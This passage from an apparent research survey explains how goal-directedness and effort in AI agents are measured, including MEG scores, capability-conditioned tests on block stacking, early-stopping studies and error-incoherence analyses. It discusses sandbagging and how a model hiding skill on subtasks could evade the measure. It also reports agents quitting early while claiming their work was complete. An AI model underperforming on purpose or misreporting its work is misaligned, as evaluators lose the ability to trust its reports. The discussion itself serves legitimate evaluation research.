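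If the evaluator does not know the agent's goal, she can search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. For example, she may suspect that the mouse cares about the cheese but not know how. If utility functions that differ only by rescaling count as the same, there are three possibilities: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as an adjustable utility function. The search may miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the highest score.

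The evaluator must still choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the evaluator leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. One theorem makes this choice easier. If an agent can influence next week's events only through tomorrow's, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's, so an evaluator does not have to look far into the future to find evidence of a long-term goal.

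Two small experiments used a simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a corner without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. One experiment varied the goal's size from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Easier goals generally scored lower because more policies do well on them, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The search over unknown utilities gave scores between 32.1 and 35.4 for all four sizes. Even with a large goal region, the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares. With one square, the search found 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true goal, so the search can miss the best utility function.

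The other experiment replaced some of an optimal policy's actions with random ones. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score from the search fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Even at 10%, the true goal scored far lower than the utility function found by the search. This is probably because MEG models an agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random actions are as likely next to the cliff as anywhere else. The score thus depends on whether the agent's mistakes fit this model, as well as on how strongly it pursues the goal.

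### Scoring a policy without naming its goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for any goal at all. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks an action for each state at random. The other assigns random rewards to the transitions between states and computes the best policy for those rewards. The score is

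G(π) = P(π | best policy for random rewards) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose there are ten possible policies, so the random method produces each 10% of the time. If one of them is the best policy for 30% of random reward functions, its score is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because pursuing a few distant rewards requires looking further ahead.

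A realistic agent has too many possible policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each method. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of coming from the reward-based method, the estimate of G is p / (1 − p). For the policy in the example, an accurate classifier would give p = 0.75, so the estimate would be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

In small random worlds with ten states, the best predictor of whether a policy was optimal for some reward was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies that moved between states and kept more options open were more likely to be optimal for some reward. In a larger test with a simulated taxi, the classifiers rated trained policies as strongly goal-directed. But when Xu and Rivera randomly replaced many of the actions that kept the taxi in the same state, the classifiers rated the altered policies even higher.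 Random changes should not make a policy more goal-directed, so the classifiers seem to have learned partly to detect movement.

They also adapted the idea to language models. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token, some on ten random tokens per answer, and some on only one. A classifier given the models' internal activations could distinguish the three kinds, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two even on a dataset it was not trained on. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this treats sparse feedback as if it were goal-directedness. The objection seems right, because the experiment does not test whether the copies with sparse feedback pursue anything more persistently than the others.

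Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a model's internals encode its goal in a recognisable form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. But networks can do the same task with very different weights, so this is weak evidence about activations. Arghal and colleagues recovered a coarse map from the activations of their grid-walking model, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal square. This does not establish the model's goal either, since a model trying to avoid the square would also need to represent its position.

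### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. They define the opposite planner, −p, as one that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative. Giving −R to −p therefore reverses the goal twice and produces the same policy as giving R to p.

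Our delivery robot may plan well and want parcels to arrive promptly. Or it may want to break them and always choose the worst action for doing so. The two robots take the same routes in every town, so we cannot tell them apart by watching them in more environments.

Complexity gives little reason to reject the second description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and reversing both adds very little to that length. Some absurd descriptions are among the simplest, such as a robot that has no goals and whose planner always outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description of a person is more complex than these because it has to specify all of that person's biases. People still tend to agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and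 Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

MEG has the same ambiguity. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time has a β of −ln 2 and also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. A negative score would show that the mouse avoids the cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or is systematically bad at getting it.

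An evaluator who only wants to predict the agent's actions can ignore this ambiguity, because both descriptions give the same predictions. It matters to someone who wants to satisfy the agent's goal, or to predict its actions after an upgrade to its planner. If an engineer fixed the planner of the robot whose goal is to break parcels, the robot would start breaking them.

Attributing the wrong goal to an incompetent agent is a different problem, and it does lead to false predictions. The forum post *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants to be in the trap" fits what happened better than "it wants sugar". Similarly, a chess program that loses most of its games may look as if it is trying to lose. Testing the agent in new conditions can help. If someone puts sugar and an empty trap side by side, the sugar hypothesis should predict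 the wasp's behaviour better. The post's own remedy is to include the agent's limited reasoning, knowledge and beliefs in the explanation, so the evaluator needs an account of the agent's ability as well as its goal.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

MEG measures how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. For safety, it is more important to know what an agent will do in new situations.

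Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an agent's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do in a new environment. They make three generous assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, the observer can see how much utility the agent gets, and the agent's model is correct about the effects of every decision in the original environment.

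One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, B always works and A works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

B may not be the better choice, though it looks like the obvious one, because the other 60% of patients will have that blood pressure only because of the drug and may respond differently. The AI could believe that B would work for 80% of patients on the drug and A for 20%, or that B would work for 40% and A for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything in the original environment, so nobody can tell from the AI's behaviour there which treatment it will choose.

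The record does set some limits. In the worst case for B, it fails for all of the other 60% and A works for all of them. B then has a success rate of 0.4 and A has 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. In the best case for B, the rates are 1 and 0.2. The AI's expected advantage for B is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. In general, let q be the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. When the treatment does not affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out A if and only if

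q × b > q × a + (1 − q).

With these success rates, q would have to be more than two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of limit is exact, meaning that whenever the condition fails, some model of the world fits all the observations but does not favour B over A.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the true probabilities, B's advantage is between about −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but nobody specifies how, the range is −1 to 1, so the observer cannot rule out any value. Watching the AI in several environments or knowing the causes at work can narrow the range.

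A high MEG score therefore does not by itself justify predictions about new conditions. We could predict what the delivery robot would do at an unfamiliar bridge only because we assumed it would know the odds there.

### Does the measure have to be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard have doubts about objectivity because a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they interpret MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. This dependence does little harm to prediction. Two evaluators who choose different variables may get different scores for the same mouse, but each can check her predictions against what the mouse does next.

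In some odd cases, every behaviour scores zero because the supposed goal gives no reason to expect one move over another. This happens if there is no cheese in the grid, or if the mouse's target is a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviours then count as equally goal-directed, but zero is the right score if the score is meant to measure how well the goal predicts behaviour.

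The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want the cheese now or be willing to wait. An evaluator can always add another condition to the goal, and the behaviour she has seen may fit both versions. This doesn't matter as long as both versions predict the same behaviour wherever she needs predictions. When they don't, she has to observe the agent in a situation where the predictions differ.

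Arghal and colleagues did this with their grid-walking model. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model always fetched the key, as it would whether the key was a means to its goal or a goal in itself. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model collected it in 67% of runs. The goal of reaching the square describes this model's behaviour well, but an evaluator who used only that description would miss its predictable tendency to collect useless keys.

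Other agents pose a problem even for an evaluator who cares only about prediction. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, which makes the causal model circular. The evaluator can remove the circularity by modelling each mouse as responding only to the other's earlier moves. If the second mouse has settled habits, the evaluator can also treat it as part of the environment. But if it adapts to the first mouse, a score from past contests may not hold in later ones.

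Computation is also a practical obstacle. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG may be intractable in large environments even with one agent. Measuring it also requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. These constraints limit where evaluators can use the measure, but they do not make the scores that can be computed less predictive.

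Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to run agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe their behaviour without attributing goals to them. Simulations can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to describe as a goal. But a simulation is still another environment in which researchers observe behaviour, so the results of Bellot and colleagues also limit what it can reveal about an agent's choices after release.

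## Separating effort towards a goal from ability

An agent that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, or it may have the ability and not use it. Measures such as MEG, which score how well a goal predicts behaviour, can give both kinds of agent the same low score. The difference matters for prediction because an agent with unused ability might do much better as soon as its instructions change.

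### Comparing an agent with its own best

Everitt and colleagues compare an agent's score with the score it would get by making full use of its own capabilities. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness, is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score).

All three scores are averages over many attempts. The random score comes from a policy that picks every action at random, and the attainable score comes from the best policy available to an agent with these capabilities.

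Suppose random choices average 12 points on some task, an agent averages 15, and its skills would allow 18. Its goal-directedness is (15 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 0.5. A less skilled agent that also averages 15 but could not do better has a goal-directedness of 1. A negative value means the agent does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's ability.

The 18 is difficult to find because an evaluator sees only what the agent did. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the agent on the parts of a task separately, then calculating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did separately.

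### Stacking blocks

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A language model types commands to measure, lift and stack them. Measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that repeating them gives a better estimate. A model that measured each block once would rank a 9 cm block below an 8.5 cm block about one time in three, compared with about one time in twenty if it measured each block 16 times.

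There are four main tasks:

- In information gathering, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks.
- In cognitive effort, it knows the heights and states how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- In plan and execute, it also has to build the two towers. The simulation replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of its status reports.
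- The combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

In separate tests, the model estimates the height of a single block, lists the possible ways to divide the blocks, works out the tower heights for a given division, picks the best division, and builds a given division. Everitt and colleagues record its errors on each subtask, then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size on the whole task.

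Suppose the blocks are 9, 8.5 and 7 cm high. In one simulated run, the program draws errors of −0.4, +0.2 and +0.1 from the model's record. The estimates are then 8.6, 8.7 and 7.1, so the simulated agent stacks the first two blocks and gets a tower of 17.5 cm. In another run, the errors are −0.2, −0.9 and +0.8, which give estimates of 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8. The agent then wrongly picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16 cm. The attainable score is the average over 10,000 such runs. For the other tasks, the program also limits the agent to as many divisions as the model managed to list, and adds the model's typical errors in comparing, choosing and building them.

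Goal-directedness is measured against the average height of towers built from two randomly picked blocks, which here is 16.3 cm. If the simulated towers average 17.2 cm and the model's real ones average 16.9 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.65. The model's average is only 3 mm below what a perfect score requires, so a little bad luck can change the result considerably. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

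### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They excluded models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the simulation's replies.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

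Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, because finding the two tallest blocks doesn't require accurate heights for the short ones. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, measured the two that looked tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower. The formula compares only the heights of towers, so taking fewer measurements doesn't in itself lower the score. Most models still scored below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring.

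Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their remaining shortfall could be due to chance. Neither was perfect at plan and execute, but both did about as well as their subtask results predicted, so their goal-directedness on that task was very high. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built the towers almost perfectly when given the division, but did no better than the other models when they had to choose it themselves, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

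The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except among the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of a model, though every test used the same simulated blocks.

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement still left a large gap between the model and the simulated agent. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age. Discouraging prompts reliably made answers shorter and worse, while encouragement, threats and promises of reward had mixed effects.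 A model told that there is no point in trying hard may be treating that as an instruction and following it.

If encouragement doesn't close the gap, the prompt may be a weak way to change effort, or the gap may not come from a lack of effort. Zhou and Ackerman found that directly asking models for maximum effort clearly improved their writing, so prompts can change effort. This makes it more likely that part of the gap in the block tasks comes from a missing ability that the subtasks did not test.

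The forum post *GDM paper* objects that the best models had little room left to improve because, by its reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%. Comparing them with later models would therefore require harder tasks. Experiments on newer models have used different tasks, and their results are relevant to the three assumptions behind the measure.

### Whether the parts add up to the whole

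The simulation assumes that an agent that can do each part of a task knows how to combine them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, finds that agents that can do the parts often fail at the whole task. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate across steps. An agent that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time. The simulation accounts for accumulated errors, but not for an agent's failure to recognize which skill a situation calls for.

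Everitt and colleagues argue that this was rarely the problem, because the models' written reasoning nearly always described a correct approach. On three of the four tasks, however, they had to add a hint that the first division a model thought of might not be the best. They also checked whether models did worse because the conversation was longer. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they did the whole task on their own, so length is not the main explanation. But leading a model through the steps also tells it what to do next, and it may lack the ability to work that out itself.

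In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) found a much larger gap of this kind in newer models. They gave each model a series of 60 mathematics problems of eight types and let it write only three reusable programs. Three of the types made up about 85% of the problems, so a model should wait until a type comes up again before writing a program for it. In an abstract version of the task, the model saw coloured balls in the same order and chose which three colours to keep.

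In the task with balls, Claude Opus 4.8 committed as soon as it saw a colour in only 4% of its choices, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. When the models had to write working programs, these rates were 99% and 100%. Both models always waited when they saw the same problems but could claim a type without writing code, so the mathematics did not cause the difference. For Opus, having to write code was enough to raise the rate to 92%, even though the payoff did not depend on whether the code worked.

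Under the reasoning used for the block tasks, these models have an ability but fail to use it. Wang and Xu instead call the gap a capability boundary. As evidence, they report that training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to wait when choosing balls cut its rate of committing at first sight from 74% to 6%, but did not make it more likely to wait when writing programs. An evaluator could try to separate these explanations with two prompts, one that urges the model to try harder and one that reminds it to wait for a type to recur. If only the reminder works, the model probably had not recognised that the skill applied, and calling that a lack of effort would be misleading.

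### Whether the agent tries harder on the parts

The measure also assumes that an agent comes closer to its best on a short subtask than on a long task. If it doesn't, the attainable score is too low. In the earlier example, suppose the agent is also careless on the subtasks, so the simulation gives an attainable score of 16 instead of 18. Its goal-directedness then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although its performance on the full task hasn't changed. An agent that is equally careless on the subtasks and the full task gets a perfect goal-directedness score.

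This makes the measure less useful for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), which is one of the uses *GDM paper* suggests. The measure could expose a model that underperforms only on the large task, but it would miss one that also hides its skill on the subtasks.

Everitt and colleagues reply that if the subtasks required as much motivation as the full task, there would be no gap left to explain after ruling out the effect of conversation length. The remaining gap is good evidence that the models did relatively better on the subtasks, but it doesn't establish that they did their best on them.

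Comparing repeated runs of a long task can reveal unused ability without dividing the task up. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on research-engineering problems with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop early, typically after using about a third of its time. The paper compared these runs with others of the same model on the same problem that had a similar score at that point but kept going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on average, and 7.2 points on a second set of problems. Closer matching of the runs on the first set gave gains of at least 4.7 points. The agents that stopped could therefore probably have done better with skills they already had.

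The models also ranked differently on persistence than on ability. The two that stopped earliest came last in points gained per hour allowed, but first and second in points gained per hour worked. The second ranking may overstate their ability, because progress slows during a run and they worked only through the fastest part. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the final scores could easily mistake two of the most productive models for the least able.

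### Whether the prompted goal is the only goal

Developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that balances those goals against the tower's height may take few measurements because doing so serves the combination well. It would still get a low score, because the formula measures goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to people, who weigh any task against saving energy.

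The score still helps a user predict how fully a model will apply itself to her requests, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the model pursues goals in general. The early stopping that Zheng and colleagues observed is equally ambiguous. When agents stopped, they claimed in their last message that the work was complete in 87% of cases, and they checked the clock in only 10% of runs. They may have been following a learned habit of handing in work once it looked finished, and they may also have wrongly believed they had nothing left to gain.

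### Mistakes that follow from a mistaken map

An agent can also score low because it has false beliefs. The delivery robot whose map showed the old odds for a flood-damaged bridge was right to cross, given what it knew. An evaluator who could read the agent's map could check whether the agent's mistakes made sense according to that map. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, the grid-walking model from earlier sections.

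The study used an open model from OpenAI because the analysis required access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model received the complete grid as text and moved one square at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was 66.6%.

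Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the size of the grid, the density of its walls and the length of the shortest path. If the model had been relying on a habit such as moving right whenever possible, some of the changes should have made it perform worse. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of them made a statistically significant difference to its performance.

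The useless keys, which the model sometimes went out of its way to collect, disturbed it more. In the grids with no door, it did slightly worse overall than when it needed the key, although the task was easier. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the result, because 97.2% of its moves in these grids were still optimal. In the grids with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key and 75.5% without one. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

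The researchers used probes to read the model's map. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). One probe took the activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right 39% of the time, so the information seems to be stored in a complicated form. The decoded maps usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position but often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal.

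Suppose the goal is to the model's right, but its decoded map shows the goal directly above. Moving up is then a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That reading is plausible, but the figures need a baseline. When the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a map with random errors would make many mistakes look reasonable. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%). On the smallest grids, 48.3% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, while 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right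 on the real grid. If the decoded map accurately represented the model's beliefs, it should have accounted for the model's moves better than this.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to forcing each blurred map to show a single goal square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, regardless of how the model represents the grid. A fairer test would compare the decoded maps with scrambled ones that had errors of the same size and the same number of candidate positions.

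### From readable plans to plans in use

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. With activations recorded before the model's written reasoning, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. With activations recorded after the reasoning, first-move accuracy rose to 66.5%, but accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the general layout towards the next step.

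Random guessing is a weak standard because paths often continue in a straight line. If each move repeats the previous one 70% of the time, always guessing five moves to the right will be correct about 6% of the time. The prediction after reasoning is also less impressive than it looks, since the model has usually written down its chosen move by then.

A probe can also work out an answer that the model never computed. The prompt contains the whole grid, so a probe might pick up traces of the grid and learn which moves usually follow. Arghal and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the probe. If the probe was doing the navigation, larger probes should have performed better, but they did not do so consistently. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) recommends a more direct check, which is to measure how well the same target can be predicted without the activations. In Sion's study of routes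 that a model did not choose, a probe identified the right target in 2% of cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5%. Sion also cautions that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

Even information that a model computes may not affect its behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing some parts altered the answer although probes could read little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that only a probe used changed the model's output much less than removing features that both the probe and the model used.

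Changing the activations can test whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place and inserted them into the original run. Inserting them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Inserting them at every layer always did, but that replaces so much of the computation that it provides little evidence about where the map is or whether the model uses it. The evidence linking the decoded map to the model's moves is therefore still correlational.

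Even an intervention that redirected the model would leave some doubt about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for anything yellow. Its brain might represent yellow things but not cheese, and an evaluator could not tell from the brain alone that the yellow things in the mouse's world happen to be cheese. The evaluator would have to put something yellow and inedible in the grid to find out how the mouse will behave elsewhere.

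## Separating systematic errors from random ones

An evaluator who can't tell why an agent failed can repeat the task and see whether the agent fails in the same way. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong result, while one that loses track of the task should produce different wrong results and sometimes the right one.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this contrast into a measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by pursuing goals nobody intended or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. The second possibility comes from a blog post by their co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He called people "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour, and conjectured that smarter agents are generally less coherent. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60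 animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged smarter also tended to be judged less coherent.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts one task many times, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it succeeds with probability p, its average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

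1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average result is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much its attempts differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

Two models that each fail 30% of the time can have different error-incoherence. If one has a 70% chance of success on every question, its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. If the other always fails the same 30% of questions and always gets the rest right, its average squared bias is 0.3, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0.

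For tasks scored this way, error-incoherence is the probability that the model would succeed if we picked one of its failures at random and let it try that question again. Error-incoherence is unrelated to coherence among preferences, and a model could have an error-incoherence of 0.7 while its choices fit a utility function perfectly.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They used questions from the MMLU benchmark, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench with automatic tests to check the solutions, and questionnaires about safety, such as whether a model would resist being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples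 in the prompt and took three answers with each set, so some of the variation in the answers came from the prompt.

For every task and model, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, the same was true of attempts with more actions.

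The effect of scale was mixed. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but rose on the hardest, because bias on the hardest questions shrank faster than variance. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger models in Meta's Llama 3 family were not more error-incoherent on the hardest questions.

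Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, lowers error-incoherence because it reduces variance without changing bias. If the model with a 70% chance of success averaged ten attempts, its variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.021 while its squared bias stayed at 0.09, so its error-incoherence would drop from 0.7 to 0.19. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers per question. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

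They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The networks learned to predict the next step from the current position by training on recorded paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so an early mistake affected every later position. Bias here depends on how far the average end point is from the bottom of the bowl, and variance depends on how widely the end points scatter.

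Error-incoherence rose as the paths got longer, and larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability. That seems right. A network that gets stuck halfway down the bowl is not moving toward a different target, so its bias does not represent a wrong goal. The variance here also differs from that in the other tests, because the networks always picked their most probable next token, so two runs from the same starting point would have ended in the same place.

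### What the ratio leaves out

The post's main objection is that a ratio does not show how large either kind of error is. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of about 0.999. The post questions why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to their interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary across copies of the model and over time. But this imaginary model is reassuring mainly because its bias is tiny, and we could not learn that from the ratio alone. Suppose another model guesses on 8% of questions, with a 50% chance of being right, and always answers the rest correctly. Its squared bias and variance are both 0.02, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. That is lower than the 0.7 of the model that fails 30% of the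 time on every question, although its systematic error is less than a quarter as large. An evaluator should therefore report both components as well as the ratio.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that developers already work hard to reduce the total error, and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. The ratio addresses that question, but a biased system is not necessarily pursuing a goal. As the critical post points out, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this. One reader defended the measure as meant for highly capable systems, but these can also repeat a mistake that serves no goal. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may give that date every time.

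Variance can be misleading too. Another reader noted that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors will win some rounds and lose others against the same opponent, and its losses will look like random errors.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error incoherence".

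### How accuracy raises the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the decomposition based on logarithms. When each answer is a single letter, it works out at approximately

error-incoherence = (share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (share of answers that are wrong).

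If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model errs. In an example from Graham and colleagues, a model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, although its answers vary just as much. The squared-error version has a milder form of the same problem, since error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail question equals p, the success rate.

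This can make a larger model look less consistent than a smaller one when it is more consistent. Suppose a small model answers five hard questions and five easier ones, ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to each hard question, and it gets each easier one right seven times out of ten. It makes 65 errors, and 15 of its answers differ from its most common answer to that question, so its score is 15 / 65 = 0.23. A larger model always gets four of the hard questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to the fifth, and gets each easier question right eight times out of ten. It makes 20 errors, and only 10 of its answers differ from its most common answer to that question, but its score is higher, at 10 / 20 = 0.5.

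Graham and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The result was the same on GPQA. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less often. The original finding about scale establishes only that a greater share of their remaining errors may still be avoidable on a second attempt.

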